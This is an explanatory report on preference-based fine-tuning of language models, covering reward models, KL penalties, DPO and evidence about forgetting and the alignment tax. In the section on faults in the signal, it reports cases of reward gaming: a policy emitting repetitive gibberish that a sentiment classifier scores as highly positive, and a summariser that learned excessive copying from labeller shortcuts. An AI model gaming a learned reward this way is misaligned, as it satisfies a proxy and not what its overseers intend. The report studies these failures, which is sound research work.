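# Preference-Based Fine-Tuning with Noisy or Gameable Human Labels

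## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and what is it meant to preserve?

Preference-based fine-tuning adjusts a pretrained language model using human choices between its outputs. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) from a very large body of text, and in doing so acquires grammar, facts and some ability to reason. Because the text contains both good and bad answers, the model can produce either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people hold. A model should be aware of the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. Fine-tuning on preferences is supposed to change which answers the model gives without changing its underlying knowledge.

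The labels used in this process come from people, who make mistakes, share certain tastes and can be fooled. The standard theory mostly ignores this and assumes that people's choices follow a simple statistical model.

### From choices to scores

Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good answers. They then draw two responses to the same prompt, show both to a labeller and record which one the labeller prefers as a preference label. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, released 64,832 such comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Comparisons have a practical advantage over ratings. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, first asked labellers for ratings from 1 to 10, but stopped because two good labellers would often use the scale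 differently and because scores drifted as the model changed. They had labellers pick the best of four responses instead, and comparing pairs later became the norm.

A set of choices is not yet something a model can maximise. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. It supposes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), the reward, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

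$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1}+e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred. A response one point ahead wins 73% of the time, and one two points ahead wins 88%. Adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the labels cannot determine the absolute level of the scores. The model allows for disagreement, but it assumes that the lower-scoring response wins often when the scores are close and rarely when they are far apart. At a gap of five points, it should win less than 1% of the time. A labeller who presses the wrong key on one comparison in twenty, however clear the case, violates this assumption.

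To estimate the scores, Stiennon and colleagues took their supervised model, added a final layer that outputs a single number, and trained the result on the labels. Writing y_w for the preferred response and y_l for the other, the loss to minimise is

$$L(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

which is small when the network gives the winner a clearly higher score. The trained network is the reward model. Its score is a proxy for quality, and everything that follows maximises the proxy.

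### The penalised objective and its solution

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response to a prompt, and in this role it goes by the name of policy, a word from reinforcement learning. The model as it stood before preference training is the reference model, π_ref. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]$$

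where D is the set of training prompts. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures how far the policy has moved. It takes the responses that the new policy produces and averages the logarithm of how much more probable each has become. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The coefficient β sets an exchange rate, the amount of reward that one nat of movement has to earn. A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it started (some papers write the penalty with 1/β, so that the letter means the reverse). A recent textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), gives the usual reason for the penalty: a policy that maximises the learned score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. In practice the score usually arrives at the end of the response, while implementations spread the penalty over its tokens.

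The problem has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues set out the derivation in full. For a single prompt, put both terms under one average and take out a factor of −β:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[r - \beta\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right] = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}}\right]$$

The denominator on the right would be a probability distribution if it summed to one. So divide it by its sum, Z(x), and call the result π*:

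$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The objective then becomes β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, so maximizing the objective means minimizing the KL divergence, which is zero when π = π* and positive otherwise. The best policy is therefore π*, which is obtained by multiplying each reference probability by e^(r/β) and rescaling the results to sum to one.

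In a simple example, a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the reward model scores them 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, and the products are 0.50, 0.82 and 1.48. Dividing by their sum (2.79) gives new probabilities of about 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53. The new policy's KL divergence from the reference model is 0.32 nats, and its average reward has nearly doubled, from 0.7 to 1.35. Other values of β strike a different balance between raising the reward and staying close to the reference model.

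| | A (reward 0) | B (reward 1) | C (reward 2) | Average reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0 |
| β = 10 | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.003 |
| β = 1 | 0.18 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.32 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 1.76 | 0.92 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

Because the solution multiplies the reference model's probabilities, it can only reweight responses that model could already produce. It cannot introduce new responses, and no finite penalty in the reward can reduce the probability of an existing bad response to zero. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) concludes that, once training has reached the optimum, making bad outputs even rarer requires accepting a lower value of the penalised objective.

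Real training only approaches π*. Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimum by sampling on a small test problem with a known reward, and found a significant gap between the trained policy and that estimate after two million training episodes. More training closed most of the gap.

### Two ways around reinforcement learning

RLHF in this form means fitting a second network and then running a reinforcement-learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation (PPO), that keeps sampling new responses from the changing policy. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, removes both steps by reading the solution backwards. Take logarithms of the formula for π* and solve for the reward:

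$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real model, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for all responses to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses only differences, so it cancels. Putting the remaining expression into the reward model's loss, with the policy under training in place of π*, gives

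$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

This is an ordinary classification loss on preference labels. The three-response example shows why it works. At β = 1, the log ratios of new to old probability are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. These are spaced one apart, like the rewards 0, 1 and 2, so we can recover the rewards from them up to a constant.

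Each DPO step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the other. A pair gets more weight the more strongly the current policy ranks it in the order opposite to the label. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight, the model degenerated into repeating single words. However, the weight also gives a mislabelled pair a large influence on the update, because a good policy will rank the pair opposite to its label.

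In theory, RLHF and DPO have the same optimum, but RLHF with PPO trains on responses that the current policy generates (on-policy), whereas standard DPO trains on a fixed set (offline). *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) classifies preference-tuning methods along these lines. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint in DPO as only implicit. The constraint enters through the reference probabilities in the loss, which involves only the responses in the dataset, so the loss doesn't directly measure how the policy distributes the remaining probability.

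Best-of-N selection is simpler still and leaves the weights unchanged. It draws N responses from the reference model, scores each with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. This also defines a new policy. N, like β, controls the trade-off between reward and distance from the reference model, and a larger N increases both. In the example, best-of-4 returns A, B and C with probabilities 0.06, 0.35 and 0.59, for an average reward of 1.53 at a distance of 0.56 nats. The exact optimum achieves the same average reward at 0.53 nats.

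That near-tie is typical. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) compares best-of-N with the best possible policy at the same KL, by how often each policy's responses beat the reference model's. Best-of-N's shortfall is largest at N = 2, where it is under one percentage point. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the usual formula for best-of-N's KL from the reference model, log N − (N − 1)/N, is only an upper bound. It is accurate when every response is so improbable that the N draws rarely repeat. With just two equally likely responses, the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases.

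### Where the KL penalty came from

The penalty is older than RLHF for language models. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, trained a recurrent neural network on melodies and then used reinforcement learning to make it follow rules of music theory. They penalised divergence from a frozen copy of the original network, an idea they took from KL control, a branch of control theory. They wanted to preserve what the network had learned from data and the variety of its samples. They also acknowledged that hand-written rewards are often unreliable, and used the data as a second source of guidance where the reward fell short. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) added human feedback in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*. They trained chatbots on a fixed set of conversations, using signals such as the user's sentiment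 and the length of the chat as rewards. The penalty kept the policy close to realistic replies, which the stored conversations were likely to cover.

Ziegler and colleagues, who credit both papers, used the penalty when fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, against a reward model fitted to explicit human choices. They gave three purposes for the penalty. It was meant to keep the policy from concentrating on a few outputs, and to keep it within the range of text where the reward model is valid. It also supplied part of the goal in their tasks, because labellers judged only style, such as whether a continuation was "positive and happy", and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues named only the first two purposes.

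Neither list includes the model's performance on other tasks. The idea that a small KL protects general ability was added later, or at least emphasized later, and the KL is not always small. Ziegler and colleagues let their sentiment model reach a KL of 10 nats from the original model over continuations of about 24 tokens. At that KL, a typical output of the tuned model is about 22,000 times as probable as it was before tuning.

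Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the KL penalty would be needed even with a flawless reward. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring response, which ruins it as a language model even if that response really is the best. The paper interprets the formula for π* as Bayesian updating, with the reference model as the prior and e^(r/β) as the evidence. Under this interpretation, the penalty is part of the definition of the target as well as a safeguard against an unreliable score. It can preserve variety but still fail to stop the policy from exploiting the score.

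### Three meanings of "preserving general knowledge"

People mean different things when they say that a tuned model has kept its general knowledge, but most often they mean that it scores as well as before on unrelated tasks. For example, a model tuned to write agreeable summaries should still translate and do arithmetic as well as it did. Beirami and colleagues have this in mind when they write that a small KL implies that the reference model's capabilities largely survive. But a small KL does not guarantee this, because the objective averages KL only over the training prompts. Since all tasks share the same weights, a policy can stay close to the reference model on those prompts and drift on others. Experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

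Preserving a model can also mean preserving the variety of its outputs, which was the main concern in the early papers. A pretrained model can continue a story in thousands of ways, but a tuned one may produce only a handful. Entropy, which measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability, is a common way to quantify this variety.

Calibrated confidence is the least discussed of the three. A model is calibrated if the answers it gives 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Korbak and colleagues mention in a footnote that larger models' uncertainty estimates tend to be well calibrated, which makes these models safer to use where mistakes have serious consequences. A model that has collapsed onto one answer has lost this information about its uncertainty, even if the answer is good.

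In the worked example, tuning can preserve variety but lose calibration. Let A, B and C be three answers to a factual question, and suppose the reference model is calibrated, so that answers it gives a 20% probability, as it does C, are right 20% of the time. Suppose also that labellers like how C sounds. Tuning at β = 1 barely changes the entropy, from 1.03 to 1.00 nats, and the distance of 0.32 nats from the reference model looks harmless. But the model now gives 53% to C, even though such answers are still right only 20% of the time. Neither high nor low entropy would reveal this. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the related point that low entropy means a model finds its own continuations predictable, not that they are correct.

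Some changes are desirable. With the popular misconception, the developer wants the model's answers to stop matching the frequencies in the training text. Anyone who claims that fine-tuning preserves a property therefore needs to specify the property and how it was measured.

### Three kinds of fault in the signal

The derivations above take the reward as given and assume the labels are sampled from the Bradley-Terry formula. Real labels and rewards depart from these assumptions in three ways, and the early experiments of Ziegler and colleagues include an example of each.

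Label noise means errors that favour no particular kind of response. When two of the paper's authors independently picked the best of four samples, they agreed only about 60% of the time, against 25% for random picking, even though both understood the task and were trying to be consistent. Some of their disagreement may reflect real differences of taste, but much of it looks like noise, because the samples were similar, each had some defect, and the choice could have gone either way. With enough labels, such errors tend to average out, though the authors warn that averaging does not remove every practical difficulty.

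Annotator bias is a tendency that labellers share, so collecting more labels of the same kind only reinforces it. In the summarisation experiments, the instructions told labellers to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying. The tuned model became what the paper calls a "smart copier", copying whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. Copied sentences are usually true, which could explain the copying, but accuracy alone does not explain why labellers also preferred a crude baseline, the first three sentences of the text, to human-written summaries in 89% of cases. The authors suspect that some labellers checked for copying because it was a fast way to confirm that a summary was accurate.

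Reward gaming can occur without a faulty labeller. In another test, the reward was the output of a fixed classifier that rated text as positive or negative. Without a KL penalty, the policy learned to produce strings of words such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily", which the classifier scored as 99.97% positive. Adding a bonus for variety produced more varied gibberish with the same score. The classifier had been trained on product reviews, so there was no reason to expect accurate scores on text unlike any review. It could grade ordinary text well enough, and the fault shows only under optimisation, when training steers the policy towards high-scoring outputs that the classifier misjudges.

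In practice the three are hard to separate. The preference for copying began as a habit of labellers. The reward model learned it from 60,000 labels, and the policy then copied much more than any labeller had asked for, to the point where labellers chose its summaries over the human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit posts.

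## Where has steering a model without loss of general knowledge been shown to work?

The best evidence comes from tasks where a program can check the answer. Reinforcement learning on such tasks has raised models' scores on the new task and left their scores on unrelated tasks almost unchanged, often without a KL penalty. Supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts lowered the unrelated scores much more. Two groups found this independently at the same time. Both attribute the difference mainly to the model learning from its own outputs in reinforcement learning, but they disagree about how well KL divergence predicts the drop in unrelated scores.

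### Less forgetting with a right-or-wrong reward

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open language model, separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use. They also trained OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm, to pick up a can in simulation. For each task, they trained some copies by supervised fine-tuning on correct examples from other sources. The larger models DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o wrote the mathematics and chemistry examples. The researchers trained other copies by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. In the language tasks, success meant matching a known answer or a known set of tool calls.

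The language experiments used a reinforcement-learning algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It samples a group of answers to each prompt (64 here), then makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely.

To measure forgetting, the researchers tested the tuned language models on six unrelated benchmarks, which cover common sense (HellaSwag and Winogrande), popular misconceptions (TruthfulQA), exam questions in many subjects (MMLU), following instructions (IFEval) and programming (HumanEval). They tested the robot model on opening and closing drawers. Since a method can appear to forget less simply because it has learned less, they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method reached between learning and forgetting. As the new skill improved, the old scores barely changed with reinforcement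 learning but fell with supervised fine-tuning. They fell most steeply when the new skill was mathematics, where even a small gain came with a large drop. Using a larger model didn't improve the trade-off for supervised fine-tuning on the chemistry task, where models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters were tested.

Shenfeld and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs before and after tuning, because a lower benchmark score might only mean that a model has learned a different answer format. On a scale where 1 means no change, the model tuned by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and the one tuned by supervised learning scored 0.56.

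### What predicts the forgetting

Finding out what drives forgetting takes hundreds of training runs, which is expensive with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues built a toy task called ParityMNIST. A three-layer network is given a handwritten digit and can output any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct, so many different policies can be perfectly accurate, as is usual in language tasks. They pretrained the network on this task together with FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, then tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. For one supervised version, they labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1, which is correct but arbitrary.

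When the researchers plotted forgetting against the KL divergence between the original and tuned models, the runs from both methods fell on a single curve. A quadratic fit explained 96% of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). The size of the weight changes explained much less (R² between 0.34 and 0.58), as did changes in the network's internal activations (0.52 to 0.55). In the language models, the fit to KL was looser (R² = 0.71), which they attribute to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy.

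This KL runs in the opposite direction from the usual penalty, averaging over the original model's outputs rather than the tuned model's. The direction matters little in the toy task, where the usual one reached 0.93. Both versions need only prompts from the new task, which matters more in practice. In these experiments, KL on those prompts was a good indicator of whether the model had kept its other abilities, and a developer can monitor it without knowing in advance what the model might forget.

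If KL determines how much a model forgets, then supervised training should also cause little forgetting when its labels stay close to the original model. The toy task is simple enough to test this. For each image, the researchers calculated the distribution over correct digits that was closest to the network's original one, and drew training labels from it. Supervised training on these "oracle" labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. In another test, a supervised model trained on the outputs of a reinforcement-learned one matched that model's performance on both tasks. The researchers conclude that forgetting depends on the distribution the model ends up with, not on the algorithm used to train it. Nobody can compute oracle labels for a language model, so the most direct evidence for this claim comes from a small image classifier.

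### Why learning from its own outputs keeps a model close

In the three-response prompt from the previous section, the reference model gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose that B and C are correct and A is wrong. A policy that samples its own answers, discards the wrong ones and imitates the rest moves to 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C, which keeps their original ratio. Its KL divergence from the reference model is 0.69 nats, and no policy that is always correct can be closer. Supervised training on expert answers that are always C produces an equally accurate policy, but its divergence is 1.61 nats.

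Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this kind of filtering always gives the nearest fully correct policy. They also show that reinforcement learning with a binary reward amounts to repeatedly filtering the current policy's samples and moving the policy towards those that remain. Under suitable conditions, this process converges on the nearest fully correct policy that the model can represent, without any KL penalty. Neural networks don't generally meet one of these conditions, which concerns the geometry of the set of policies, so the theorem explains a tendency but doesn't guarantee the result.

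Reinforcement learning also differs from supervised training in that it pushes the model away from wrong answers. Four methods were compared on the chemistry task to separate this effect from that of training on the model's own samples. GRPO uses the model's own samples and pushes away from the wrong ones. A simpler method, 1–0 Reinforce, also uses the model's own samples but learns only from the correct ones, and it forgot about as little as GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning learns from correct answers written by another model. SimPO, an offline preference method related to DPO, adds incorrect answers from an external model and learns to rank the correct ones above them, and it behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

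The SimPO result bears most directly on preference tuning, since it suggests that pairs of good and bad answers do little to protect general knowledge if they come from elsewhere. But the result comes from only one task, and SimPO's loss, unlike DPO's, has no reference model.

### A second study, with a different account of KL

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached the same main result with more models. They trained Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each on one of three tasks: IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, a puzzle solved by writing an equation that reaches a target number. The reward was again 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. They measured losses on the two tasks left out of training, on harder mathematics and on two safety datasets. For supervised fine-tuning, they used answers written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and kept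 only the correct ones. The table gives their results for the larger models in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

| Model and target task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, IFEval | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
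| Qwen 2.5 7B, IFEval | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

The same pattern appeared in ordinary conversation. Before training, the Llama 8B model's replies beat GPT-4's 41.6% of the time on AlpacaEval. This win rate fell to zero after supervised training on Countdown, but was 42.0% after reinforcement learning.

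The GRPO runs in the table included a KL penalty. Removing it made little difference to the trade-off between gain and loss, except for Llama models trained on IFEval. Chen and colleagues also tried REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare responses within a group as GRPO does. Models trained with REINFORCE learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot little in most runs. Both papers therefore attribute the benefit to on-policy data, and both found that most of the benefit remains without a KL penalty.

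#### The Gaussian simulations

The result was puzzling at first because a standard argument predicts that reinforcement learning should forget more than supervised training. Supervised training minimises KL(target‖policy), which is large wherever the target puts probability and the policy does not, so the policy spreads out to cover the whole target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(policy‖target), which is large wherever the policy produces something the target would not, so the policy can concentrate on one part of the target and put little probability on the rest.

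Chen and colleagues examined the argument in a model where outputs are points on a line. The ideal policy has two humps, a large one at −3 representing old knowledge and a small one at 3.5 for the new task. In the first simulation, the policy is a single bell curve that starts near the old hump, so it can reach the new one only by moving or stretching. They measured the policy's overlap with each hump on a scale from 0 to 1. By the time the policy had gained 0.9 in overlap with the new hump, supervised-style training had lost 0.64 on the old one and reinforcement-style training had lost 0.70, so the standard argument holds in this case.

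In the second simulation, the policy started with two peaks, a large one near the old knowledge and a small one at 0.5, partway to the new task. Reinforcement-style training moved the small peak toward the new task and left the large one almost in place. Supervised-style training took probability from the large peak to cover the new examples, and lost 0.12 of the overlap with the old knowledge for the same gain on the new task. Lowering the learning rate avoided this loss, but the policy then failed to learn the new task.

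The researchers think language models resemble the second case, because a pretrained model already has many modes and some of them probably lie near the new task. This seems plausible for instruction following or arithmetic, but it is an intuition drawn from one-dimensional curves. It also implies a limit, since reinforcement-style training began to cause forgetting too when the researchers moved the new task further from the small hump.

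#### Where the two papers disagree

Shenfeld and colleagues treat KL from the original model as the quantity that determines forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between KL and forgetting across 18 runs of their smaller models (R² of 0.27 for a linear fit). The correlation is low partly because it pools tasks with vastly different KL values. Recalculating it from their figures for each task gives 0.75 for IFEval and 0.90 for both MMLU and Countdown, although each value is based on only six runs.

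Even within a task, KL mainly separates reinforcement learning from supervised training and is much worse at ranking the supervised runs. Chen and colleagues compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning with Self-SFT, which trains on correct answers written by the initial model. In four of the six comparisons, the version with the larger KL forgot less. No safe KL threshold holds across tasks either. A Qwen model trained by Self-SFT on MMLU lost 14 points elsewhere at a KL of 3.0, while a Llama model trained by GRPO on Countdown lost nothing at a KL of 70.6.

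Self-SFT is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the training distribution is what matters. By Shenfeld and colleagues' argument, correct answers sampled from the initial model come from the nearest fully correct policy, the same target as the oracle labels in the toy task. Yet the smallest Llama model lost 34.6 points on other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU, compared with 0.3 after GRPO, and its KL was 39.3, compared with 4.1. The model evidently moved well past the distribution that its training data came from, probably because it saw only a few fixed answers per prompt and learned to reproduce those specific answers, but neither paper tests this explanation.

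Sampling new answers from the model at the start of each pass through the data removed most of the forgetting, and the model still matched or beat ordinary supervised training on target-task accuracy. This takes much less computation than sampling at every step. The result also suggests that answers sampled once, before training, are not enough and need to be replaced as the model changes.

### Steering by preference outside language

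The studies above taught skills. Some of the favourable evidence on preferences in the ordinary sense comes from robotics, where "retention" means the robot can still do its original task.

*FDPP* (Chen, Jha and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned simulated robot policies that had learned from human demonstrations. A human annotator compared pairs of states, and the researchers fitted a Bradley-Terry reward model to 1,024 labelled pairs for each preference. They then tuned the policy with PPO and a KL penalty. In one task, the robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target, and the annotator preferred that the pusher stay out of one corner of the workspace. The robot learned to go round the corner, which roughly doubled the average run length and reduced the success rate from 98% to 90%. In a stacking task, the annotator preferred blocks that sat closer to centre or at a smaller angle to each other.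 Both preferences agree with the goal of stacking, and success rose from 88% to 92% and 96% respectively.

The KL penalty mattered here, unlike in the language studies. With a small penalty, performance on the pushing task fell sharply, because the learned reward covered only the preference and not delivering the block. In mathematics, by contrast, the reward directly measures success at the task.

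Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PrefPI*, tried to push robots towards behaviour that the original policy almost never produces. In each round the robot attempts the task many times, and the method picks out the preferred attempts. The model then learns two distributions, one of preferred attempts and one of all successful attempts, and exaggerates the difference between them:

$$p_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto p(\tau)\left(\frac{p_{\text{preferred}}(\tau)}{p(\tau)}\right)^{w}$$

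Here τ is one complete attempt and w sets the strength of the steering. In the simulated experiments with PI0.5, a large pretrained robot model, w was 5. In this idealised form, an attempt twice as common among the preferred ones therefore receives 32 times the weight. The signal was very clean because the preferences concerned measurable quantities, such as speed or how high the robot lifted an object. On a real arm, 150 labelled attempts raised the lifting height from 10.7 to 19.8 cm, and the success rate stayed above 90% in most rounds.

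Harder steering reduced task success by 20 to 30% in simulation, and on one task only about 30% of attempts still succeeded. The initial policy for that task had hardly varied its movements. A controlled comparison supports a link between low variation and lost success. A policy trained on more varied demonstrations reached about 24 cm with over 85% success, while one trained on less varied demonstrations reached about 20 cm with roughly 50%. Rho and colleagues also retested FDPP with 50 labelled attempts per round. It beat their own method on one steering task but made no meaningful progress on another, and they suspect that so few labels don't yield an accurate reward model.

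Researchers who fine-tune image generators most often want to preserve variety. In *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) replaced the fixed penalty coefficient with β₀ − A, where A is the amount by which a sample's reward exceeds the average for its prompt. With β₀ = 1 and A limited to between −1 and 1, the coefficient ranges from 0 for the best images to 2 for the worst. The penalty uses the Wasserstein-2 distance, which suits this type of generator better than KL does. The reward was the CLIP score, a trained network's rating of how well an image matches its prompt.

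Tuning Stable Diffusion 3 in this way raised the CLIP score from 29.3 to 33.0 and left diversity unchanged at 5.1. A method with a fixed penalty reached a CLIP score of 31.4, but its diversity fell to 3.9. DPO reached 31.3, and its diversity of 4.8 was within the margin of error of the original model's. The adaptive method also raised four other learned measures of image quality, match to the prompt and human preference, so the model probably wasn't just exploiting CLIP. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the adaptive penalty, because Fan and colleagues also changed the main training loss to push the model away from poor images. Their rule also relaxes the penalty where the reward is highest, which is sensible only if high rewards can be trusted.

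### A consistent signal, and often one that stops

None of these experiments involved labellers who contradict one another. In the language tasks, a program compared the output with a known answer or an explicit instruction. FDPP's annotator applied simple rules about position and angle, and PrefPI's preferences followed quantities that could be measured with a ruler or a clock. CLIP can be wrong about an image, but it always gives the same image and prompt the same score.

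GRPO learns from differences in reward within a group of answers, so the binary rewards also stop changing the model once every answer in the group is correct. Scores from a reward model, however, seldom tie, so some answer is nearly always above the average and training continues to favour it.

In the three-response example, if a checker marks both B and C as correct, the policy earns full reward at 0.6 and 0.4 and gains nothing by moving further. If a reward model instead gives B one point and C two, training without a penalty would push all the probability onto C, 1.61 nats from the start instead of 0.69. This would happen even if C earned its extra point only because labellers liked how it sounded. Shenfeld and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes a reward of 0 or 1. PrefPI's preferences have no fixed maximum, because a robot can nearly always lift a little higher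 or finish a little sooner. The robot's success rate fell when the researchers kept pushing for more, even though the rankings were accurate.

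## Does general knowledge also survive training on human feedback?

Most general knowledge survives moderate training on human feedback, but less reliably than it survives training with a reward that a program can check. In a 2026 experiment that trained a model against learned scorers and kept it close to its starting point, the model's score on a test of exam knowledge hardly changed. An earlier experiment optimized a learned reward much harder, and the model got worse at reading comprehension and translation as the reward rose, even though it was training on its own outputs.

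### The alignment tax

The problem became widely known through InstructGPT, a set of GPT-3 models that OpenAI tuned to follow instructions. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) first trained GPT-3 on labellers' demonstrations, then optimised it against a reward model using PPO with a KL penalty. The tuned models did worse than GPT-3 at reading comprehension (the SQuAD and DROP benchmarks), common-sense completion (HellaSwag) and translation from French. The researchers called this loss an alignment tax, and OpenAI attributed it to training the models only on customers' tasks.

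Their remedy was to keep rehearsing the original task. They added a third term to the usual objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\text{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The new term, weighted by γ, is the pretraining objective. It rises when the model gives a higher probability to ordinary text z from the pretraining data. The KL penalty restrains the policy only on customers' prompts, whereas this term covers text of every kind. Mixing in pretraining text greatly reduced the losses and made little difference to labellers' preferences. They chose answers from the largest model trained with this mix over GPT-3's 85% of the time. But on TruthfulQA, the smallest such model was slightly less truthful than a GPT-3 model of the same size, while the other PPO models were more truthful. The smallest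 model's result could be due to pretraining text containing the misconceptions that TruthfulQA tests.

Comparing InstructGPT with GPT-3 can't show which stage of training caused the tax. Ouyang and colleagues trained on the demonstrations for 16 epochs, although the model began to overfit after one. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues found that supervised training caused far more forgetting than reinforcement learning in their experiments, so some of the tax may have come from training on the demonstrations.

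In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) isolated the effect of the preference stage by comparing each model with its own instruction-tuned starting point. They trained OpenLLaMA-3B, an open model with 3 billion parameters, to be helpful and harmless, mainly through rejection-sampling fine-tuning. In each round, the current model generates 32 responses to each of 2,048 prompts, a reward model selects the best response to each prompt, and the model is fine-tuned on the selected responses. Over ten rounds, the reward rose while reading comprehension and translation scores kept falling. Scores on common-sense question answering rose at first, then fell.

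### Averaging the weights from before and after

Lin and colleagues compared many ways to reduce the tax, including early stopping, penalties on weight changes, and LoRA, which trains small added matrices in place of the full weights. All of them preserved more ability but gave up some reward. The best trade-off in nearly every setting came from a method that needs no further training. It takes the weights θ₀ from before RLHF and the weights θ from after it, and averages them one by one:

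$$\theta_{\text{avg}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta$$

The averaged model is the old model at α = 0 and the new one at α = 1. A developer can try any value in between after training, whereas changing the KL penalty requires a new training run. In PPO runs with penalty coefficients of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, a larger penalty reduced forgetting somewhat, but averaging gave a much better trade-off.

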